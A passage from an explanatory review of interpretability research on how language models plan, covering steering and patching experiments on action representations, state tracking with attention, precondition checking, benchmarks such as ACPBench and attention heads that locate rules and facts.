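For positive steering, they collected vectors from 40 correctly solved problems. For about 100 other problems per naming, they took the first 2,500 tokens of each trace, altered the hidden states in the last 1,000, and let the model finish. The table below gives the average change in accuracy over 14 namings, in percentage points. The *p*-value is the chance of a gain at least that large if steering had no effect.

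| Layer | In-naming vectors | Cross-naming vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 (*p* = 0.042) | +1.8 (*p* = 0.044) |
| 30 | +0.6 (*p* = 0.313) | +1.4 (*p* = 0.139) |
| 40 | +0.6 (*p* = 0.274) | +1.4 (*p* = 0.021) |
| 50 | +0.4 (*p* = 0.365) | +0.9 (*p* = 0.075) |

Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The effects are small, and even the largest gain in the table is only about 25 more solved problems in roughly 1,400 attempts.

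The statistics are also fragile. Three of the eight results pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but the tests are one-tailed, so they count only gains as evidence. Two-tailed tests would double the *p*-values and leave only the cross-naming result at layer 40 below the threshold. With eight tests, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and none of the results would pass. The tests also treat the 14 namings as independent, although they all use the same underlying puzzles. Still, all eight averages are positive, which would be a little surprising if steering did nothing, even given that every condition shares the same unsteered baseline.

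The paper's opening diagram shows a much bigger improvement, from 33 to 43 per cent. That figure is for the original mystery names. In-naming vectors added 10 points there and cross-naming vectors 11, at the best of layers 20, 30, 40 and 50. Choosing the best of four noisy results inflates the gain. Over all 14 namings, the best-layer gains average about 4 points, more than twice the average at any fixed layer in the table. The gains also varied widely between namings. In-naming vectors added 9 points for the gardening words but nothing for a set of legal terms ("prosecute", "acquit", "testify" and "appeal").

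Layer 40 has the lowest *p*-value, but it lies in the range where mismatched vectors helped about as much as correct ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the action vectors share some structure. This can't be a direction common to all four actions, because the subtraction removed it, so the late gains remain unexplained. The result at layer 20 is more informative because neither random nor mismatched vectors helped at about that depth. However, the researchers also used layer 20 to choose the steering strength, and they don't mention using a separate set of problems for that.

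The gains could be small even if the model makes substantial use of the vectors. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A vector taken at token 7,000 may work less well at token 2,000, where the surrounding text is still about what each action does.

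Symbolic patching tests whether the model can work with an action's abstract meaning once the original hidden states for its name are gone. The replacement vector is

*r*_sym(*a*) = *r*_mean + *k* · *r̄*(*a*)

where *r*_mean is the overall average for action words (or for predicate words) and *k* is 10 or 20. Correctly matched vectors gave higher accuracy than shuffled ones at both values of *k*. This is evidence that the difference between one action's vector and another's matters to the model.

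The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that symbolic vectors can replace many of the originals "with minimal performance loss". This is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy also stayed reasonable when a single vector replaced every action. The patch doesn't change the definitions in the prompt, so the model may recover much of what it needs from them. Values of *k* as high as 10 or 20 also exaggerate the differences between actions, probably well beyond anything in a normal trace.

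Negative steering produced the clearest results. Subtracting vectors at layers 10 to 30 caused a loss of 2.9 points relative to the shuffled control. At layers 10 to 20, the loss was 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.0.

However, the shuffled control isn't neutral. Because the action vectors sum to zero, subtracting the vector for "stack" from a mention of "pick up" will on average push the hidden state slightly towards "pick up". If the shuffle swapped actions with one another, the control may have helped the model a little, which could account for some of the 2.9 points. The result still suggests that the match between word and vector matters, but it doesn't measure exactly how much worse the model does without the correct vectors.

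The interventions make it likely that QwQ-32B uses these representations to some extent, especially in its middle layers. The evidence that the representations are independent of particular names is weaker, because the cross-naming average includes the naming under test and its advantage over in-naming vectors at layer 20 is only 0.2 points. A better test would leave that naming out of the average. The experiments also change action and predicate words together, so they can't show which matters more.

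All the causal tests used one model on four-block problems. Kharlapenko and colleagues posted the paper in February 2026, and no revision, replication or direct reply seems to have appeared since.

### When a model learns a new meaning but doesn't use it

There is direct evidence that a model can represent a new meaning without being able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) studied the word grids of Park and colleagues again and added layouts in which the words form a line. They call a representation "inert" in a given context if researchers can detect it but it does not causally affect the model's response.

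The models tested were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and one other open model, OLMo-2-13B. When the answer directly followed the list of words, the models reliably continued with a valid neighbour. They struggled when the list was in the user's message and the answer was in a separate reply, even though only a short instruction and some formatting tokens separated them. The hidden states matched the layout equally well in both cases.

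Lepori and colleagues then gave the models a harder task, in which the list was followed by examples of a rule and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. One such rule was to replace each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The best scores were about 40 per cent, on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75 per cent, so their main difficulty was using the layout. The words' hidden states also reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the list, so the model may have partly lost the new meanings by the time it needed them.

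Leading reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt spelled out the grid, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 100 per cent. Written reasoning seemed to help only some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistently less accurate when prevented from reasoning in writing, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was sometimes more accurate.

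A planning trace is a more favourable setting than these tests because the model keeps using "attack" for the same puzzle in the same text, and doesn't have to carry its new meaning over to a different task. Even so, Lepori and colleagues' results mean that the growing similarity between QwQ-32B's vectors doesn't by itself show that the model uses them. The evidence that it does depends on the interventions, which had small effects.

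Lepori and colleagues suggest that models might do better if new meanings were available to earlier layers. In QwQ-32B, the action clusters separate only at around layers 20 to 30, so each time the model processes the word "attack", its lowest layers start from the everyday meaning. The model could partly make up for this by repeatedly writing out in its trace what attacking a block does.

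## How a model can track which facts are true after each action

To decide whether it may attack block A, a model needs the facts that hold at that moment as well as the meaning of "attack". A conventional planning program keeps a list of current facts and updates it after every action. The list isn't strictly necessary, because the initial state and the history of actions already determine the answer. To find out whether a fact *p* holds just before action *a*ᵢ, one can look back for the latest action that affected it:

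*j* = the largest number below *i* for which *p* ∈ add(*a*ⱼ) ∪ del(*a*ⱼ)

If *a*ⱼ, the most recent earlier action that affected *p*, added *p*, then *p* is true. If *a*ⱼ deleted *p*, then *p* is false. If no earlier action affected *p*, it is true only if it was true at the start. This rule always gives the same result as updating a list of true facts after each action, because an action either leaves *p* unchanged or overwrites its old value. An action is valid if all of its preconditions are true under this rule.

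In the three-block problem, the rule gives these results for two of the facts:

| After step | Latest action to affect "A is clear" | A is clear? | Latest action to affect "C is clear" | C is clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | none | no | none | yes |
| 1 unstack C from A | step 1 (adds) | yes | step 1 (deletes) | no |
| 2 put down C | step 1 (adds) | yes | step 2 (adds) | yes |
| 3 pick up A | step 3 (deletes) | no | step 2 (adds) | yes |
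| 4 stack A on C | step 4 (adds) | yes | step 4 (deletes) | no |
| 5 pick up B | step 4 (adds) | yes | step 4 (deletes) | no |
| 6 stack B on A | step 6 (deletes) | no | step 4 (deletes) | no |

Stacking A on C at step 4 requires C to be clear, and step 2 was the last action to affect whether it is. Picking up B at step 5 requires B to be clear. No earlier step affected that fact, so the lookup goes back to the initial state.

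### One attention head per fact

An attention head is well suited to this kind of lookup, since it compares a query at the current position with keys at earlier ones. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2026), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, designed a one-layer network around the idea and called it the STRIPS Transformer. Each token is a whole action, and each fact *p* has its own head with three numbers per action:

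- the query *Q*(*i*) is 1 if *p* is a precondition of *a*ᵢ
- the key *K*(*j*) is 1 if *a*ⱼ adds or deletes *p*
- the value *V*(*j*) is 1 if *a*ⱼ deletes *p*

The score *Q*(*i*) · *K*(*j*) is 1 only where an earlier action affected a fact that the current action needs. The head attends to the latest such position and copies its value. A value of 1 means the precondition is false. The network marks an action as invalid if any head returns 1. The heads work in parallel, so one layer can check every precondition, however long the plan is.

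Suppose a model considers picking up C after step 4. For the head that tracks "C is clear", steps 1, 2 and 4 all have a score of 1. Step 4 is the latest of these and it deleted the fact, so picking up C is invalid.

Ordinary softmax attention has trouble here because it has no built-in preference for the latest match. It would give the three steps equal weights and average their values (1, 0 and 1) to about 0.67, unless information about position raised the score of the latest one. The STRIPS Transformer instead uses stick-breaking attention, which works backwards from the current position and lets each match take its share of whatever weight is left:

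weightᵢⱼ = *S*(*i*, *j*) · Π (1 − *S*(*i*, *k*)), for every *k* between *j* and *i*

Here *S* is the score. If the three steps each scored 0.9 instead of 1, step 4 would get a weight of 0.9, step 2 would get 0.09 and step 1 would get 0.009.

A head returns 0 when no earlier action has affected its fact, so the network would accept a plan that starts by picking up A, even with C on top of it. Núñez-Molina and colleagues fixed this by putting the initial state into the sequence as extra actions. The first makes every fact false, and then one action for each initial fact makes that fact true. With C on top of A, the lookup for "A is clear" now ends at the action that made every fact false.

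### Star-free languages

Núñez-Molina and colleagues proved that, with the right parameters, their network correctly classifies every action sequence in a STRIPS domain. They built on two results from the theory of formal languages, where a language is a set of allowed strings of symbols. If each action is a symbol, the valid action sequences form a language. Lin and Bercher (2022) analysed planning problems this way in *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL*, and Núñez-Molina and colleagues credit them with showing that the language is star-free.

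A star-free language is one built from single symbols using only union, concatenation and complement (everything not in a given set). It is called star-free because it can be defined without the star operator, which means "repeat any number of times". Some repeating patterns are still star-free. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) gives the example of *ab* repeated, which one can define by ruling out strings that start with *b*, end with *a*, or contain *aa* or *bb*. The strings made of an even number of *a*'s are not star-free, because recognising them requires counting.

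The hand in Blocksworld follows the *ab* pattern, and the latest action alone shows whether it is empty. If a button toggled a light, a model would have to count the presses to know whether the light was on. STRIPS has no toggle actions because each action always sets the same facts to the same values.

Yang and colleagues proved that transformers with hard attention, in which each head attends to a single earlier position, recognise exactly the star-free languages. Such a transformer can therefore check STRIPS plans of any length. The result doesn't transfer directly to real language models, which use softmax attention. Yang and colleagues defend hard attention as a reasonable approximation, partly because heads in real models often concentrate on very few positions.

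*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) collects proofs that softmax transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only some star-free problems for inputs of every length. Nobody knows exactly which problems they can solve if precision can grow with the input. A softmax transformer can still track facts correctly up to some fixed length, which may be all a short plan requires.

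The same paper introduces StateBench, a test in which models track variables through long lists of updates. In some tasks, each update overwrites a variable with a new value, and STRIPS facts resemble these variables. Four recent models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on these tasks. On harder tasks, such as swapping two variables, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Tracking STRIPS facts is thus one of the easier forms of state tracking, and leading models largely manage it.

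### What transformers learned from action sequences

Núñez-Molina and colleagues tested whether training finds suitable weights in five domains, using random action sequences with each action labeled valid or invalid. The models never saw the intermediate states. They received the initial facts as extra actions, and at the end of each sequence they had to judge whether test actions were valid. Each test action had a single fact as its precondition, so judging the action amounted to judging whether that fact was true.

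The researchers compared the STRIPS Transformer with three standard transformers. One used stick-breaking attention without encoding position, and the other two used softmax attention with common position encodings, rotary and sinusoidal. Most training sequences had up to 50 domain actions and most test sequences up to 200, but the limits for the maze were 200 and 400. The table gives the percentage of test sequences in which a model judged every action correctly, averaged over three training runs on the larger version of each domain.

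| Domain | STRIPS Transformer | Standard, stick-breaking | Standard, rotary | Standard, sinusoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (8 blocks) | 28.6 | 99.8 | 36.3 | 23.7 |
| Ferry (8 cars) | 53.8 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 25.8 |
| Sliding tiles (8 tiles) | 65.0 | 99.7 | 40.2 | 25.3 |
| Maze (7 × 7) | 2.1 | 95.8 | 57.8 | 51.0 |
| Logistics (5 cities) | 90.2 | 98.7 | 41.2 | 28.1 |

The network with the lookup rule built in did much worse than the standard transformer with stick-breaking attention. It often failed even on its training data, scoring an average of 54 per cent in Blocksworld and 16 per cent in the maze. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suspect its parameters are hard to optimise. It did far better in Blocksworld when the sequences started from a fixed set of 100 initial states, scoring 99.6 per cent on the long test sequences.

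The two softmax models had a different problem. They classified at least 99 per cent of the training sequences correctly but failed on longer ones. In StateBench, small transformers also learned to track overwritten variables at their training length of up to 256 updates. Without position information, they began to fail as soon as the sequences got longer. With rotary encoding, they didn't begin to fail until roughly ten times the training length.

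Núñez-Molina and colleagues also extracted explicit planning rules from the standard transformers. They applied the test actions after every step to reconstruct the state, then recorded which facts almost always held before each action and which ones the action usually changed. A conventional planner used these rules to solve new problems. With rules extracted from short sequences, it solved every problem in four domains and 98 per cent of those in the maze, even when the rules came from the softmax models. With rules extracted from the softmax models on long sequences, its success rate fell to between 0 and 32 per cent.

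The softmax models had evidently learned the correct preconditions and effects, at least well enough for a majority vote to recover them, but couldn't apply them reliably over long histories. Because these experiments measure only the models' answers and don't intervene on individual heads, they can't show whether the standard transformers use the lookup rule or another method that gives the same results.

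### Combining actions across layers

The lookup rule works because STRIPS actions overwrite facts. It fails when the result of an action depends on the previous state. For example, if an action swaps the first two objects in a row, no single action determines which object is now first.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this harder kind of tracking. They trained Pythia and GPT-2 models, most of them with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after every rearrangement, without seeing any earlier answers.

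One conceivable method is to apply one action per layer, but 100 actions would then require about 100 layers. A faster method combines neighbouring actions into one larger action, then combines the larger actions in the next layer. After *l* layers, the hidden state at position *t* covers the last 2ˡ actions:

*h*(*t*, *l*) = the combined effect of actions *t* − 2ˡ + 1 to *t*

If each layer combines neighboring actions in pairs, seven layers are enough for 100 actions, because 2⁷ is 128. The same method would work for planning. For example, "unstack C from A" and "put down C" combine into a single action that moves C to the table and leaves A clear. The six-step plan would take three layers.

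To find out which method the models used, Li and colleagues patched hidden states between sequences that differed only in the first action. At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden states at every position up to a chosen point. If each layer combines neighbouring actions, information about the first action should move towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double in length with each layer. They found this pattern in some models, and found no evidence that models processed one action per layer.

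Other models first computed whether the actions combined into an even or an odd rearrangement, meaning one that takes an even or odd number of swaps. This is easy to work out by counting the odd rearrangements in the sequence. The models did this in their early layers, which ruled out half of the possible answers, and then combined the actions to find the answer among the rest. They tended to do less well on longer sequences. Sometimes models learned different methods only because their training data was in a different order.

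Li and colleagues caution that matching patterns are necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a particular algorithm. They also leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language, and they didn't test planning problems.

### Writing the state down

A model that writes out each new state doesn't have to process the whole history in one forward pass. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small model similar to GPT-2 on three tracking tasks with 60 possible states each. The simplest was addition modulo 60, and the hardest used a set of rearrangements of five objects. The model read a list of actions, then wrote the state after each one. It learned all three tasks almost perfectly, even on sequences with 100 times as many actions as the model had layers. A standard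 transformer that didn't write out states failed as sequences got longer.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of individual components with those from a prompt that led to a different state. On the rearrangement task, the feed-forward blocks in the last few layers and the first feed-forward block at the position of the current action had the largest effect on the next state. Replacing the outputs of attention heads had little effect, although some heads carried the current action to the position of the last written state. The late feed-forward blocks appear to combine this action with the last state to produce the new one.

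When Zhang and colleagues falsified the most recent state in the model's written text, its accuracy on the next state dropped to 1.7 per cent, while falsifying any earlier state made almost no difference. The model was therefore relying on the last state it had written and not recomputing it from the full list of actions. After training on examples with such errors, the model reached 89.6 per cent accuracy, probably by recovering the true state from earlier hidden states.

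The method still has a length limit. A version trained on sequences of up to 20 actions was right 99 per cent of the time with 20 actions, but only 24 per cent of the time with 24 and never with 30.

A planning model that writes "A is clear" in its trace should not have to identify the last action that affected this fact when it needs the fact later. That action may be thousands of tokens back. The model also has to work out the action's effect only once. This should matter most in Mystery Blocksworld, where using the lookup rule requires the model to recognise that "feast C from A" makes "province A" true.

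The model may write something false and then rely on it. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a wrong state always leads to another wrong state if the model applies the next action correctly. In planning, a later action can correct the error, because it replaces whatever the trace said about the facts it affects. If a trace wrongly states that C is clear after step 4, an illegal action can look valid, but only until the next action that makes C clear or covers it.

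## How a model checks an action's preconditions

Once a model has the current facts, it still has to compare them with what an action requires. Take "pick up A" at the start of the three-block problem, when C is on top of A. A full check has four steps:

1. Find the rule for picking up: the block must be clear and on the table, and the hand must be empty.
2. Bind the rule's variable to the named object. Putting A in place of *x* gives "A is clear", "A is on the table" and "the hand is empty".
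3. Look up each of these facts in the current state. They are false, true and true.
4. Combine the answers. One is false, so the action is invalid.

A network may not perform these steps separately, since it writes an action over several tokens and could spread the check across them. "Pick up" requires an empty hand whichever block comes next, so once the network has written those words, only the other two preconditions affect which block it should name. After "unstack C from", at most one block can complete a legal action.

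Researchers have found attention heads that do something like steps 1, 3 and 4 in logic puzzles, but not in planning problems. The evidence for step 2 is indirect. Models often give correct answers that would be hard to reach without it.

### Asking a model whether an action is valid

The simplest test is to describe a state to the model and ask whether an action is valid in it. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) includes this test as one of seven kinds of planning question, across 13 domains. A program first worked out *O*(*s*), the set of valid actions in each state *s*.

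A yes/no question asks about one action from inside or outside *O*(*s*), and a multiple-choice question offers one valid action and three invalid ones.

One of the domains is a good test of binding. Eight people each have one item, and the only action is for two people to exchange items. Carol has a frisbee, Alice a zebra, Zoe a guitar, Vic a whale and Heidi a necklace. Exchanging Carol's frisbee for Alice's zebra is valid, but exchanging Zoe's guitar for Vic's necklace isn't, because the necklace is Heidi's. Every name in the wrong options appears in the description, so a model has to connect each item with its owner and can't reject an option by spotting an unfamiliar word.

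The table gives the percentage of correct answers about valid actions across all 13 domains, after two worked examples.

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 |
| Llama-3 8B | 73 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 95 | 87 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 89 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 93 | 95 |

Each format had only 130 questions, so the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview on yes/no questions is only five answers. Even so, the larger models of 2024 usually answered correctly when asked whether a given action was valid.

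The worked examples show each step of the check. One asks whether a ferry at location 0 can sail from location 1 to location 0. The steps are that the ferry must be at location 1 to make the trip, that it isn't there, and that the answer is therefore no. Writing out the steps didn't always help. When Kokel and colleagues compared prompts on multiple-choice questions of all seven kinds, Llama-3 70B and a small model from IBM's Granite family did best with two examples that gave only the answers.

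After fine-tuning on questions from eight of the domains, the eight-billion-parameter Granite model correctly answered 99 per cent of the yes/no questions about valid actions in those domains, but only 74 per cent in the five domains it hadn't seen. It had scored at chance in the unseen domains before fine-tuning, so it learned something general about checking actions, but much of its skill was tied to the domains it had trained on.

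Models do much worse when they have to come up with the valid actions themselves. Huang and colleagues used a harder version of the benchmark that asks models to list these actions without giving them any candidates. Accuracy averaged about 16 per cent, 66 points lower than on yes/no questions. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest models in the study, scored 39 per cent with its reasoning mode on.

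A model can check preconditions fairly well and still score low when asked to list every allowed action. The three-block problem has 18 candidate actions, and a model that judged each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently, would get the whole list right in 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 40 per cent of cases. Qwen3.5-27B also correctly answered 93 per cent of the questions about whether a given plan works, which can't be done reliably without checking preconditions. It seems to have more trouble generating every candidate than judging the ones it is given.

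Huang and colleagues also had the model write a Python program to encode the problem and enumerate its states, and its score on listing valid actions fell to 28 per cent. They analysed the failures on two other kinds of question and found that most came from mistakes in the program, often in how it encoded the problem. So the model could fail before looking up any facts, at least when it wrote code.

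Leading models presumably check actions much more reliably than the open models in this study, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved many competition problems that required long plans with no invalid actions.

### Validity in the hidden states of fine-tuned models

Emami and colleagues looked for the result of the check inside their fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2. They used Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and a simplified form of Logistics, in which one airplane carries three or four packages between cities. For each domain, they trained models on three kinds of plan:

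- Random walks consist of two to five valid actions chosen at random. The state where the walk ends becomes the goal.
- Cycle-free random walks are similar, but never return to a state they have already visited.
- Near-optimal plans come from a conventional planning program.

The models that wrote only actions were tested on 166 unseen problems per domain, similar to those in their training data. On average, about 99 per cent of their plans were valid and reached the goal.

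The validity probes used the hidden states of every possible next action, appended in turn to a partial plan. In all the models, the probes' F1 scores rose through the lower layers and reached about 1.0 by the middle ones. A probe that detected only whether the hand was empty could not score this high. At the start of the three-block problem, the empty hand rules out all but nine actions, and only two of those are valid. A probe that classified all nine as valid would have perfect recall but a precision of 2/9, giving an F1 of only 0.36.

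Probes for individual facts gave much more uneven results. In models trained on random walks, they predicted "the hand is empty" perfectly but did poorly on "*x* is on *y*". In Logistics, they did worst on the location of a package. The unevenness may be partly due to the balance of examples, since the hand is empty about half the time but a particular *x* is rarely on a particular *y*.

The design of the test also makes it easier to predict whether the hand is empty than where the blocks are. The fact probes had to predict the state after the appended action, not the state in which its preconditions must hold. In Blocksworld, the name of the latest action is enough to tell whether the hand is empty afterwards, so a perfect score on that fact is no evidence that the model tracks the state. Whether B is on D, however, may depend on an action several steps earlier or on the initial state.

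The hidden states clearly encode whether an action is valid, but "*x* is on *y*" is hard to read from them, even though validity can depend on it. For example, unstacking C from A is valid only if C is on A. This may be because the model never gathers all the current facts in one place. When it processes "unstack C from A", its attention heads could retrieve only the facts that action requires by finding the latest action that affected each one. The hidden state would then contain the result of the check but not unrelated facts, such as whether B is on D. Alternatively, the model may store such facts in a form that a linear probe can't read. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

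### Why a valid action can have a low probability

A model that can tell valid actions from invalid ones might be expected to give the valid ones higher probabilities. To test this, Emami and colleagues gave each candidate action a score, the average log probability of its *n* tokens:

score(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | the text before *t*ᵢ), for every token *t*ᵢ in *a*

They then counted the test plans in which every valid action scored higher than every invalid one. The table gives the percentages for models that wrote only actions.

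| Training plans | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 82 |
| Cycle-free random walks | 36 | 33 |
| Near-optimal plans | 9 | 4 |

The training data largely explains these percentages, so they are weak evidence that the models fail to express the result of the check. Emami and colleagues interpret the contrast with the probes as a sign that language models know more than their outputs show, which may still be true.

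Training pushes a model's probabilities towards how often each action comes next in the data. If a random walk chooses uniformly among the valid actions, and the goal gives nothing away, the ideal prediction is

*P*(*a* | *s*) = 1/|*O*(*s*)| if *a* is valid, and 0 otherwise

A model that learns this will rank all valid actions above all invalid ones. When the training plans are near-optimal, the ideal prediction is close to 1 for the action the planning program chose and close to 0 for every other action. At the start of the three-block problem, unstacking C from A should get nearly all the probability. Picking up B is legal and picking up A is not, but a good plan starts with neither, so training does little to make the model rank one above the other. The model may well represent picking up B as valid and still give it almost no probability, because the action doesn't help. Consistent with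 this, models trained on near-optimal plans gave a probability of almost 1 to the action they chose and hardly any to other valid actions.

Cycle-free walks leave out some valid actions too. After unstacking C from A, the model could legally put C back, but a cycle-free walk never does this because it would return to the starting state. Any Blocksworld action can be undone by the next one, so after every step this training data excludes at least one valid action. Emami and colleagues also suggest that this explains the gap between the two kinds of random walk.

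Even ordinary random walks don't make all valid actions equally likely. Each training sequence begins with the goal, and the walk always ends at that goal within five steps. Near the end of a walk, valid actions that lead away from the goal must be rare, which may be one reason the scores stop at around 80 per cent.

Averaging over tokens adds some noise. "Unstack C from B" is invalid, but it differs from the favoured "unstack C from A" by one word, so most of its tokens have a high probability. It could easily outscore a valid action that starts with a different verb.

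Missing information about the state doesn't seem to be the main problem. In Blocksworld, models that wrote out the full state after every action ranked all valid actions above all invalid ones in 83, 20 and 19 per cent of test plans for the three kinds of training data. Writing out the state improved the result for near-optimal plans and worsened it for cycle-free walks.

### What the probes leave open

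The researchers appended each candidate action before reading the hidden states, so the probes show that a model can register whether an action is valid once it has been written, but not that it checks candidates before choosing one. The probes do seem to detect more than improbable text. Invalid actions are improbable, but in models trained on near-optimal plans, most valid actions were too, and the probes still separated them from invalid ones.

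Researchers could test for a causal role by adding the direction for "valid" to the hidden states while the model chooses between a legal and an illegal action, then checking whether the illegal one becomes more likely. Emami and colleagues did not intervene in this way.

Their tests on larger problems suggest that a model can have good information about validity and still write invalid plans. Validity probes still scored well for all three Blocksworld models. However, the models trained on cycle-free walks and near-optimal plans wrote valid plans for 53 and 64 per cent of problems, respectively, with six blocks, and for 4 and 10 per cent with ten blocks. Between 51 and 72 per cent of the plans from the model trained on ordinary random walks were valid, perhaps because it had learned to write short ones, but none reached the goal in these tests.

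However, Emami and colleagues ran their probes only on plans without invalid actions, so their results don't show what the hidden states contain just before a model takes an invalid action. The hidden states might already mark the action as invalid, in which case the model did the check but didn't act on the result. If they mark it as valid, the check itself went wrong, probably because the model had the wrong facts or the wrong rule.

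Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in general models that they hadn't fine-tuned. They trained linear probes on hidden states from Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a candidate answer to a planning question was correct, and compared the probes' predictions with the models' own verdicts. Across several kinds of question, the probes were right 66 per cent of the time and the models 50 per cent. The probes did best on questions about what an action changes, where they were right 88 per cent of the time. In 45 per cent of those cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong.

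This comparison favours the probes, which, unlike the models, were trained on labelled answers to the same kinds of question. Some of the gap may come from models being poor at giving verdicts in the required form. A probe could also pick up regularities in the questions that have little to do with planning.

### Attention heads that find rules and facts

Probes can reveal the outcome of a check, but not how the model arrived at it. The best evidence about the components involved comes from logic puzzles, which also require a model to find a rule and look up the facts it depends on. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied short problems like this one:

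- Rules: C is true if A or B is true. E is true if D is true.
- Facts: A and D are true, and B is false.
- Question: is C true or false?

After a few worked examples, the model has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, here "A is true". If the question asks about E instead, the proof should start with "D is true". Hong and colleagues ran the model on both versions and patched activations from one run into the other. They measured how this changed the logit difference, the difference between the model's scores for the two possible first words.

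Four families of attention heads were found in Gemma-2-9B. The table describes one head from each family. Its last column shows how much of the normal logit difference remained when a further test left that family out of the circuit.

| Family | Example | Where the head attends | Left without this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule locating | layer 19, head 11 | over 85% on the conclusion of the rule in question | −0.97 |
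| Rule moving | layer 23, head 6 | about 50% on the variable in the question | −0.40 |
| Fact processing | layer 26, head 12 | about 60% on the sentence with the relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | layer 30, head 9 | about 80% on the variable that starts the correct proof | −1.11 |

The heads seem to work in sequence. The rule-locating head connects the question with the right rule. The rule-moving head carries this information to the position where the answer begins. The fact-processing head uses it to find the relevant fact, and the decision head picks out the word to write.

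In a further test, Hong and colleagues ran the model on the original question but replaced the activations of most attention heads with those from the altered question. When only 13 heads, drawn from all four families, ran normally, the model kept 94 per cent of its usual logit difference. When no heads ran normally, the figure was −100 per cent, meaning that the model favoured the altered question's answer just as strongly. Leaving out any one family removed most or all of the effect, so all four are needed.

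Attention weights alone could be misleading about what a head does, so the researchers tested the heads with more specific changes. Swapping the order of the two rules doesn't change the answer, but it should disrupt a head that finds a rule by its position. Patching in keys from the swapped prompt most affected the rule-locating heads, while swapping the truth values of the facts most affected the fact-processing heads.

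Mistral-7B and the larger Gemma-2-27B have similar families of heads. In all three models, the heads do little with the rules and facts until the question appears. A planning model that worked this way would look up an action's preconditions when considering that action, rather than keep an up-to-date list of everything that was true. That would fit the puzzling results for "*x* is on *y*". Emami and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-following version of Gemma-2-9B, so their model may well have contained these heads, but nobody appears to have looked for them in the planning models.

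Preconditions are joined by "and", so they only partly match the puzzles on which Hong and colleagues studied the two smaller models. Those puzzles used only "or", because the models were less accurate with "and". A model could still use the same method to check whether an action is invalid, since an action is invalid if its first precondition is false, or its second, and so on. The STRIPS Transformer combines its heads in this way. Gemma-2-27B handled both kinds of puzzle and has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Changing one word to the other strongly affected these heads.

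### Matching the conditions of a rule

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examines longer chains of deduction in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models. At each step, the model writes down every statement it has proved so far, chooses one or more of them as premises, chooses a rule and writes the conclusion. A premise must already be proved and satisfy a condition of some rule. It should also fit the search order in the worked examples. Choosing an action in a plan is similar, because the action must be valid and help reach the goal.

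One test by Nguyen and colleagues is close to the final step of a precondition check, because the model has to decide whether a rule's conditions are all met. They wrote pairs of prompts with slightly different rules. In one prompt, the premise the model has chosen is enough to apply a rule. In the other, the rule that uses this premise also requires a second one. By patching activations between the two prompts, they found attention heads in fairly early layers that read the rules' conditions, and heads in the middle layers that match those conditions with proved statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, two heads in layers 11 and 12 pass information about conditions to a head in layer 19.

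Selecting a rule depends on very few attention heads. Patching a single head in Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

Nguyen and colleagues then set the outputs of the most important heads to zero. Removing the heads for premises, conditions and rules together, about 3 per cent of the total, reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to almost zero in all four models, from about 50 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 65 per cent in Qwen3-8B. The models still wrote in the correct format, but their reasoning was wrong. Removing the same share of heads at random reduced accuracy much less.

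These heads do more than deduction, since removing all of them also lowered scores on a general knowledge test considerably more than removing random heads did. Setting a head to zero throughout a text is a drastic change, so some of the collapse may come from general disruption.

Results also vary between model families, and a head that appears to look up facts in one model may have no clear counterpart in another. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar ablations, replacing heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. In Qwen3 models, removing the heads that retrieve facts reduced accuracy far more than removing heads with no assigned role. The roles weren't cleanly separated in Llama 3.1, and a Mistral model deteriorated sharply whichever heads the researchers removed.

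None of these studies involved planning actions, and the puzzles leave out two difficult parts of the check. First, the puzzles' rules contain no variables. "A implies C" is always about the same two statements, but the rule for unstacking has to be filled in with C and A in the right order, so the puzzles can't show how a model binds a rule to particular objects. Second, a statement proved in a puzzle stays proved, whereas each action in a plan can make earlier facts false. A head that retrieves "A is clear" from the start of the prompt may therefore return something that is no longer true.

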